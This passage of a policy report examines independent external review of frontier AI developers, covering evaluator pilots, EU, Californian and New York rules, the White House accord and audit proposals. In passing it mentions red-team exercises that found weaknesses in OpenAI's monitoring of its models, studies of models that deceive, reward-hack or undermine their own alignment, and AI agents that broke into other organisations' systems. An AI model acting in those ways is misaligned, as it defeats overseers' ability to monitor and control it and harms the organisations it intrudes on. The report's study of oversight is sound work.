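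The former employees gave three different accounts:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that "talking to METR was my job", and said he received no further details.
- **Wang** said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruitment, and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked.
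- **Balesni** said he believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' behaviour open to monitoring.

The day before OpenAI's statement, the three had published a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight groups. They denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to The Information, a technology news outlet, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

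The public accounts conflict less than they first appear to. OpenAI could have accepted that Korbak's job was to talk to METR and still objected to something he sent or how he sent it. It could regard the disclosure as a confidentiality matter, while he regards it as part of a safety investigation. Wang's explanation does not involve METR, so the three cases may have had different causes.

Nobody has published the messages or the rule that Korbak allegedly broke. METR should know what it received from him, but its duty of confidentiality may prevent it from saying. METR does not appear to have commented publicly on the dismissals.

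METR continued to work with OpenAI. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tried to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several new vulnerabilities.

### Why evaluators need employees who can talk

An evaluator cannot always tell from a company's documents what they leave out. In METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, a follow-up question led Anthropic to correct an answer about how it had trained a model. OpenAI gave similar assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR could not check them without someone who knew the training process.

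The Hugging Face investigation had this problem too. METR was initially due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI later invited it back twice to examine more data and run more experiments, because gaps in the data had weakened earlier drafts of its report. An outsider can ask for a missing record only after learning that it exists, often from an employee.

OpenAI also has good reasons to control what its employees share. Staff who work with evaluators may know how the company trains its models, where its monitoring is weak or which security flaws its models have discovered. A leak could help competitors or attackers, and an employee with good motives can still misjudge the risk. OpenAI may also have to withhold details of a personnel investigation to protect the privacy of those involved.

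But even a justified dismissal can deter other employees if they don't know what their colleague did wrong. An engineer who isn't sure whether METR may see a file can lose their job by sharing it and risks little by staying silent. If many employees stay silent, METR will still receive answers from OpenAI, but fewer people will volunteer that an answer is incomplete.

OpenAI could reduce this effect without publishing secrets by giving staff written rules on what they may share with each evaluator and naming someone who can quickly approve doubtful cases. The board's Safety and Security Committee could also examine the evidence against the three in private and report whether their communication with METR played a part. It is not publicly known whether the committee has done so.

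### OpenAI's promises since September

OpenAI made its broadest promise before the dismissals. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators by pledging that OpenAI would also give outsiders access similar to an employee's.

On 16 November OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for a secure workspace, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. By including METR, OpenAI continued a relationship that the dismissed employees had feared it might end.

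Two of the organisations, Apollo Research and Transluce, have described their projects. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether its models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. They will examine training, tests and internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect models' reasoning about such behaviour. Transluce has a six-week project to assess how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. It will report its findings to the company and the public, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

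NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but he praised the choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. He found OpenAI's claim that the pilot satisfied the White House accord on independent evaluators plausible, but worried that the company was retreating from Altman's stronger commitment.

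The criticism is fair about access. Apollo's team will work under "scoped rules of access", and employee-level access would presumably let it follow a problem beyond the agreed subjects. A limited project can still find serious flaws, as the three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring did.

OpenAI's sample contract treated its own terms as confidential, but OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If OpenAI's rules keep Apollo from speaking freely with employees, Apollo should be able to tell the public.

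## What laws and government agreements require of outside review

METR and Apollo Research work inside Anthropic and OpenAI because those companies invited them. As of early December 2026, no American statute required a frontier developer to let an outsider test a model or review a decision to release it. The strictest rule is in a European Union code that companies can choose not to sign. California requires large developers to disclose how much they used outsiders, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an auditor.

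### The EU Code's rule on outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, try to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. The Act lets them use their own staff, outsiders or both for this work.

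A code of practice published in July 2025 is more demanding. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), covers only models with systemic risk. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. There are two exemptions, which *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also describes:

- **The model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one.** The earlier model must already have been through the Code's process. The new one must do no better on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must know of nothing else that would make it riskier.
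- **The company cannot find a qualified evaluator.** It has to start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If nobody suitable comes forward, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The company appoints the evaluators, who qualify if they know the risk in question, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets.

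The Code's access rules require much more than many outside testers have had. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists the model's internal activations, its chains of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards as examples of adequate access. Google's outside testers for Gemini 1.5 Pro could turn down its safety filters but could not look inside the model. The Code also treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, about twice as long as METR spent on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A company may not store and analyse evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission.

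The first draft of the Code called for independent expert testing before deployment, "such as by the AI Office" (the European Commission's AI regulator) and by third parties, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The final appendix no longer names the AI Office as a tester.

The results go mainly to that office, and the public may see only a summary. A signatory must attach any available reports from its outside evaluators to the model report it submits, or explain which exemption it used. An evaluator who found a serious danger could therefore be confident that a regulator would learn of it, which METR could not assume under OpenAI's sample contract terms.

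Appendix 3.5 covers tests of the model and does not require an outsider to judge the decision to release it. The Code relies mostly on people inside the company to judge that decision. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital department, explains that providers must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. A company can assign assurance to its internal auditors.

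### How much force the Code has

The Code is voluntary. Providers can meet the AI Act's requirements by other suitable methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A signatory that skips the outside evaluation breaks the Code, but the Commission can fine it only for breaking the Act. The signatory would have to convince the AI Office that its own tests were good enough.

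The AI Office has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a Commission spokesman warned that it could also withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

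The Act also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, either when the documents it has requested are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses these experts access. They would come closer to grade 3 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of independence than any reviewer has under METR's or OpenAI's arrangements, because the company could not choose them or keep them out.

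So far, the only reported enforcement has been formal requests for information from the AI Office. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the first were sent on 24 August. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that they were sent on 1 September to more than 30 recipients.

The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents, in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered "external evaluation" as well as security and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act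 applies to these incidents. The Act regulates models that a company places on the EU market, so it gives weaker authority over models that are still in testing or that only the company's staff use.

### How OpenAI turned these duties into its own rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both its official safety framework under Californian law and the public summary of the longer framework that the EU Code requires. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, internal models that might get around human oversight.

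In its single paragraph on outside experts, OpenAI says it "may solicit and obtain input" from them when it assesses risks or decides whether safeguards are sufficient. They could include independent evaluators, people who stress-test the safeguards, or experts who advise the Safety Advisory Group on a proposed release. Elsewhere, OpenAI promises to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, drawing on advice from that group and from external experts "as available and appropriate".

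OpenAI's public summary of its framework therefore presents the use of outside evaluators as optional, although the Code makes it a duty. The full framework may contain a firmer promise, and as a signatory OpenAI is bound by Appendix 3.5 whatever the summary contains. But someone who read only the summary would not learn that OpenAI had accepted this duty.

OpenAI is much more definite about internal review. It will reassess the framework at least once every 12 months, and its legal department will decide what to take into account. Every six months it will consider whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It will present material changes to the framework to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for its models in the EU, and will publish its reasons for each change within 30 days.

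METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model for companies that want to write such a document. It is written as if by a hypothetical developer, draws on the Code and on California's law, and has a separate section on independent external assessors.

Anthropic also keeps a compliance framework separate from its main safety policy. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the framework as weaker than the main policy and said it contained nothing binding on internal use of models. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

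### California and New York: disclosing whether outsiders took part

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework describing, among other things, its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

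A company can satisfy both requirements without using outside reviewers. It could explain in its framework that it relies on its own staff, and state in each model's report that no third party took part. Customers, journalists and investors would at least know whether outsiders had been involved. They did not know this when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, and Google declined for months to confirm who had tested it.

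SB 53 requires companies to follow their own published frameworks, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company's framework says that METR "will" test every new model, skipping a test is illegal. OpenAI's wording, "may," does not create that legal risk. The law therefore gives cautious company lawyers a reason to keep commitments about outside reviewers vague, though a company that wants to be trusted can choose to make them enforceable.

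The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This makes it harder for a company to present a short, narrow test as a thorough outside review. Companies must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used internally, normally every three months, but the public does not see it.

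New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and amendments the following spring made it similar to California's law. When the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish a framework and disclose any third-party involvement in their assessments, on much the same terms as in California. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

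### The audits that legislators removed

Both states considered requiring outside review. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, tried again with SB 53. In July 2025 the bill included annual audits by an independent third party, starting in 2030, to check whether a developer had followed its own safety policy. The legislature removed the audit requirement in September, shortly before passing the bill. New York's RAISE Act also began in early 2025 with a requirement for a yearly independent audit, but no longer had one when the state's legislature passed it in June.

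In an October 2026 reply that Mowshowitz reproduces in full, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 and was "not the limiting factor" in how strong the law became. He did not mention audits specifically.

Under the version of SB 53 that required audits from 2030, an auditor would have reported whether a company followed its own safety framework, much like the annual check that Anthropic has promised to commission. A company with a weak framework could have passed every year by following it. Even so, the auditor would have had a legal right to see evidence, and the attorney general would have had a way to learn of broken commitments. California now depends largely on what companies disclose and on employees, whom SB 53 protects if they report serious dangers.

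### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI). Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the signatories included the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. In December, the White House listed SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI.

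The accord has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside check, and a board committee that receives reports from everyone involved. For the outside check, companies are to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. This reviewer assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".

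The result of an outside review depends heavily on what the company intended. If a developer designs its monitoring to catch attackers with one account, an evaluator could correctly report that the monitoring works as intended, even though an attacker with ten accounts would get through. The accord also does not ask the evaluator to consider whether the company should release a model.

Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but this does not weaken the objection. Anthropic is paying Accenture for its evaluations, while METR takes no money from AI companies, and both arrangements are acceptable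 under the accord.

The original text had no dates. The administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported, and told companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December it agreed deadlines with the six companies:

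| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

A company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, uses the word "auditor" and omits the accord's alternative, "evaluator". It is unclear whether the officials meant to exclude groups like METR, which does not call itself an auditor.

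The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that his adviser David Sacks credited him with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety, whereas Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". A company that openly missed the deadline would risk only embarrassment and the administration's displeasure, though a company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor might face a case under ordinary consumer protection or securities law.

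That displeasure may matter to companies, because the government buys AI, controls chip exports and can make business difficult for them in other ways. In June 2026 Trump also signed an executive order on government review of powerful models before release. It set a 30-day window, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. However, the order instructs federal agencies and leaves the hiring of independent reviewers to the companies.

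### Bills in Congress

The accord allows for its measures to become law later. By early December Congress had not passed a bill requiring independent audits of frontier developers. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the strictest requirements in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. Developers of advanced AI would have to submit their systems to a Department of Energy testing programme, which would use independent third-party assessments where feasible. A company that deployed a system without complying would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. Because the government would run the programme, companies could not choose a lenient tester.

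A year later, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. The bill includes civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, Mills reported. Such a regulator could also set standards for outside reviewers, which nobody in the federal government now does.

Supporters of compulsory audits can point to the weaknesses of voluntary review. Anthropic called off METR's check of its computing power halfway through, and developers could leave METR's joint assessment without anyone knowing. A legal duty would give reviewers a right to the evidence, and a careful company would no longer put itself at a disadvantage by allowing outside review.

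Opponents of mandatory audits have two good practical arguments. Very few people can assess frontier models well, and they are already busy. Auditors also have no agreed standard to follow, so a law passed now might make companies pay for checklist audits that miss the real dangers but reassure the public. Desai, who wants tougher rules, worries that an expensive process would shut out smaller developers.

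The shortage of auditors is a better reason to delay an audit requirement than to have none, which is presumably why SB 53's audits would have begun only in 2030. Firms are more likely to train auditors if they know that companies will have to hire them. The lack of standards is a more serious problem, because a law that required an audit without defining one would have the same main weakness as the accord, but with penalties for companies that didn't comply. Analysts have proposed standards, but no legislature has adopted them.

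Federal legislation could also reduce existing protections. Anthropic's leaked draft bill, a variation on the proposed Frontier Act, would have overridden many state laws. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others, and "not clearly superior to passing nothing". Replacing SB 53 with a federal audit requirement could make things worse if the auditors were weak and the states lost their power to act.

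### A release with only internal review

Suppose Corvid, the hypothetical developer whose model crossed its threshold for cyberattacks, releases a much stronger model in March 2027. Corvid is large enough for the California and New York laws to apply, sells in the EU, and has signed both the EU Code and the accord. Its own staff test the model and approve the release. It has not hired or looked for an outside evaluator or auditor.

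| Instrument | Has Corvid broken it? | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes, since the model is not similarly safe to an earlier one and Corvid did not search for evaluators | No fine under the Code itself, but the AI Office may demand information or evaluate the model, and can fine Corvid if its tests fall short of the AI Act |
| SB 53 | No, if Corvid discloses that no outsider took part and its framework never promised otherwise | Up to $1 million per violation if it hides this or breaks its own framework |
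| RAISE Act | No, on similar conditions | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| White House accord | Yes, since Corvid missed the deadline to hire an auditor | None in law |

The answers would change if Corvid's circumstances were different. If it had never signed the Code, it could forgo outside evaluators without breaking a commitment, but it would still have to satisfy the AI Office that its evaluation was adequate. If it had advertised for evaluators for 20 business days and found nobody qualified, it could claim the exemption. If it had already hired an accounting firm to check its controls once a year, it would probably comply with the accord even if no outsider examined the new model, because the accord does not require a new assessment for each release.

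Corvid could also fix both breaches fairly cheaply. It could hire Lantern, the nonprofit that reviewed its earlier model, to test the new one for 20 business days and then check that Corvid's monitoring works as intended. If Lantern found a serious weakness, Corvid would have to take the finding into account and include Lantern's report in what it sends to the AI Office. But Lantern could not delay the release under any of the four instruments. Only the Commission could intervene, and it would probably do so after customers had begun using the model.

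## What analysts count as independent external review

Researchers have published auditing standards of the kind that legislators left out of legislation. Some researchers would accept only an outsider who can examine the whole company. Others would accept a check that a developer follows its own safety framework, or auditors employed by the company who report to its board.

### AVERI's definition and its four levels

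The most demanding proposal comes from Miles Brundage and colleagues. Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of frontier developers. They propose that auditors verify a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

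Auditors would look at the whole company because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. A company's public chatbot might be well protected while a more dangerous internal model is not. Staff might change a product's filters a week after the audit. Thieves could run a stolen model without any of the safeguards the auditor had tested. Anthropic's unfiltered conversations with contractors were a gap of this sort.

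The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What an audit could establish | What it could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, with queries to several versions of one system and a small set of internal documents | That the system has no glaring problems | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
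| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with safety cases, decision records, samples of training logs and staff interviews | That the company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with access to every model, process and relevant employee | That the company has not hidden a major training run | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
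| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | That the company is complying even if it has tried hard to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1 the auditor relies mostly on what the company says. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered, repeats some of the company's tests, and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3 the auditor watches major decisions as the company makes them and must be paid by someone other than the company. AAL-4 is based partly on arms control and could be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Governments would probably have to take part at this level.

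Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they rated the best existing practice as AAL-1 and counted METR's pilot review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples. They concede that some other industries would not call such limited work an audit.

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic went further. It resembles AAL-2 in length and access, but METR studied only one question and could not compel Anthropic to meet its requests.

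### Reviews of compliance

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower review, which assesses whether a company follows its framework but not whether the framework is adequate.

It is difficult to check whether a company has kept its commitments when they are vague. One solution is to translate each commitment into specific "controls" that a reviewer can check. For example, a company might promise that its safety case will stay accurate after a model's release. The controls could be two named employees who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. The reviewer would then test a random selection of these controls. Without them, a review may become a formality, because almost any conduct would satisfy the commitment's wording.

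The paper describes three versions of such a review. In the "minimalist" version, a large accounting firm reads high-level documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, and the company tells the public only that a review took place. The "more ambitious" version adds a specialist AI evaluator, internal reports and staff interviews, and the company publishes the overall result. The "comprehensive" version adds technical evidence and a public summary.

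Homewood and colleagues rate the big accounting firms highly on compliance work and on handling secrets but low on AI expertise. They rate evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research highly on AI expertise but low on experience of compliance reviews. Hiring both would cover the gaps, but it would complicate the contract and make it less clear who is responsible for the result.

### Auditors who report to the board

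The third proposal keeps the auditors inside the company. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that part-time directors are responsible for overseeing risk but depend for information on executives, who may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. In banks and many other listed companies, an internal audit team works independently of senior management and reports directly to the board. The head of internal audit tells directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's report to them on the size of the risks.

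At a frontier developer, an internal audit team could examine how staff decide which dangerous capabilities to test for, attend the meetings where they interpret the results, and question conclusions that suit the release schedule. It could also receive complaints from whistleblowers. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can spot bad practice.

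OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not count as independent external review, because it answers to the company's leadership. An internal audit team could give the board's Safety and Security Committee a source of information besides management's briefings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adds that such a team could help a company meet its duties under the EU's code of practice.

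Many real arrangements would satisfy one of the three proposals but not another. Suppose Corvid, the hypothetical developer, promises in its framework to test its monitoring against attackers who use a single account, and does so every year. A compliance reviewer would pass it. An auditor of the kind Brundage and colleagues describe should fail it if good industry practice includes testing against attackers who use many accounts. Corvid's internal auditors might find the same weakness sooner and tell the board, which would satisfy Schuett. But Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to provide credible assurance by itself, and customers could not learn what the auditors had found.

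Three weeks of tests on one Corvid model could qualify as an audit at AAL-1, the lowest level, but would not show whether the company had kept its other promises and would not give its directors a continuing source of information. The other two proposals would fill those gaps.

### How assessors score the developers

Few companies promise any of this in writing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked the results for consistency.

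The median overall score was 18%. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would have scored 75%. Most of the missing commitments therefore already exist somewhere in the industry.

The table sets these scores beside a broader ranking, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

| Company | Framework score, overall | Framework score, governance | Safety index, summer 2026 |
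|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 1st, C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 2nd, C |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 4th |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 3rd, C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 7th, F |

G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that promises annual external audits of its compliance, scored highest on outside review, at 90%. Anthropic scored 75%, OpenAI 50%, and Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI 10% each. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, a conflict of interest that the study discloses. All 12 companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference or suppression, a criterion that matters a great deal for independence.

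Stelling and colleagues also found that many frameworks leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Nine of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but a framework can name the person who approves a release and still leave open who could overrule that person or order a pause. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a pause. OpenAI scored 90% for having an advisory committee but only 50% for the committee's ability to challenge management, because leadership can decide without it.

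These scores measure what companies promise rather than what they do. A company could score well for promising to hire an auditor and then choose an incompetent one, while a company with good practices it hasn't made public could score badly. Some of the scores are also out of date, because the study assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten.

The safety index has a broader scope. Its reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using public information and material from the companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. They ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a range of outside testers. But eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out that the index does not certify that a company's models are safe in use. Axios' *AI companies retreat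 from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

**Meta** does better on analysing threats than on governance. Its framework sets out specific scenarios for how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, but mentions outside experts only as a possibility. Meta accepted more scrutiny than it had promised by taking part in METR's joint assessment in early 2026. It rose from sixth to fourth in the safety index between editions.

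Microsoft's written framework comes closest to Schuett's proposal. It assigns responsibility for risks to named senior roles and is subject to the company's independent internal audit, for which it received the highest score of the 12. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors examine the dangers of AI models or only check that staff followed procedure.

**Amazon** has unusually detailed rules on protecting its models from theft. If a model crosses a critical threshold, the testing team must report this to the executive in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. All of them work for Amazon, and the framework scored zero on internal audit. Amazon has published some details of outside evaluations, but METR's joint assessment did not include Amazon or Microsoft.

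**xAI** has the weakest record of the four. Its framework protects whistleblowers and is the only one of the 12 that specifies levels of access for outside reviewers, but it barely explains how the company decides whether to release a model. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. It fell from fourth to seventh place in the index, with a failing grade and a score of 0.65, compared with Anthropic's 2.66.

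### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on reviewers whom companies choose and pay comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories must hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Working with the state regulator, they randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new auditing system, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors.

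Under the new system, each plant got a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Other engineers returned without warning to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Auditors reported that only 7% of the plants that kept the old system exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Plants under the new system also polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

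This is a good reason to worry about arrangements such as Anthropic's with Accenture. It also supports changing several things at once, because every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, and the trial cannot show how much each would have achieved alone.

The Gujarat results carry over less well to the content of AI reviews. A second engineer can measure the same chimney a few days later and compare the reading with a legal limit. Two competent teams might examine the same model and disagree in good faith about whether it would deceive its developer, and without a known right answer, nobody can tell which team to reward for accuracy. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a second auditor with the same access could repeat an audit, which would at least expose careless work. Gujarat's regulator could also punish a plant that broke the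 limit, so an honest report had consequences. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors to match with them, whereas a handful of frontier developers share a small number of specialists.

METR's main problem is that it depends on developers for access, not money, so central payment would not solve it either. In Gujarat, the law required factories to admit the auditors. For METR, the more useful part of that system would be an outside body that assigned it to a company and guaranteed its access.

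Companies often want a reputable auditor, which gives paid auditors a reason to protect their reputations, but the auditors of Enron and Wirecard still missed enormous frauds. Brundage and colleagues list other sources of money, including insurers, a levy on the industry and a fund run by a regulator. They consider the evidence too thin to choose between these, but they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

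### Access or independence

An evaluator who works inside the company can find things that an outsider cannot, but may become reluctant to lose that access. The argument over METR's work at Anthropic is largely about which effect is stronger. The internal auditors Schuett discusses are an extreme case because they have the most access and the company pays their salaries.

The auditors in Gujarat could measure the smoke and still reported the wrong numbers, so access is not enough. Independence without access is also of little use for questions about internal models, because an outsider with no ties to a developer cannot tell from the public product whether the company has trained a model to hide its reasoning. For these questions, a reviewer needs access first, and stronger protection against pressure as the access deepens. The AVERI levels follow this pattern, with rules on auditors' income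 at AAL-2 and a ban on payment by the company at AAL-3.

Strict independence also limits the available expertise, because many of the people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members hold them if they disclosed it. Anthropic's rule for reviewers of its Risk Reports is stricter because it bars everyone who does the review from holding shares in the company. Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. A firm that specialised in frontier developers would have so few clients that it could hardly stay below that limit.

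### Whether a reviewer should be able to stop a release

None of the three proposals gives the reviewer a veto. Schuett leaves action to the board. Homewood and colleagues describe a company that commits in advance to delay certain steps, such as releasing a model, until it has fixed any breaches in key areas. Their minimalist version involves no delay, and their comprehensive version does not require the company to fix every breach first. They think such a requirement would be expensive and would turn employees against the reviews.

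The argument for letting reviewers block a release is that a company under commercial pressure can publish a critical report and release the product anyway. One argument against it is that a reviewer with a veto would share the blame for every release it allowed. The company would also have a much stronger reason to hire a lenient reviewer, and employees might tell the reviewer less if an honest answer could stop a product they had spent a year building.

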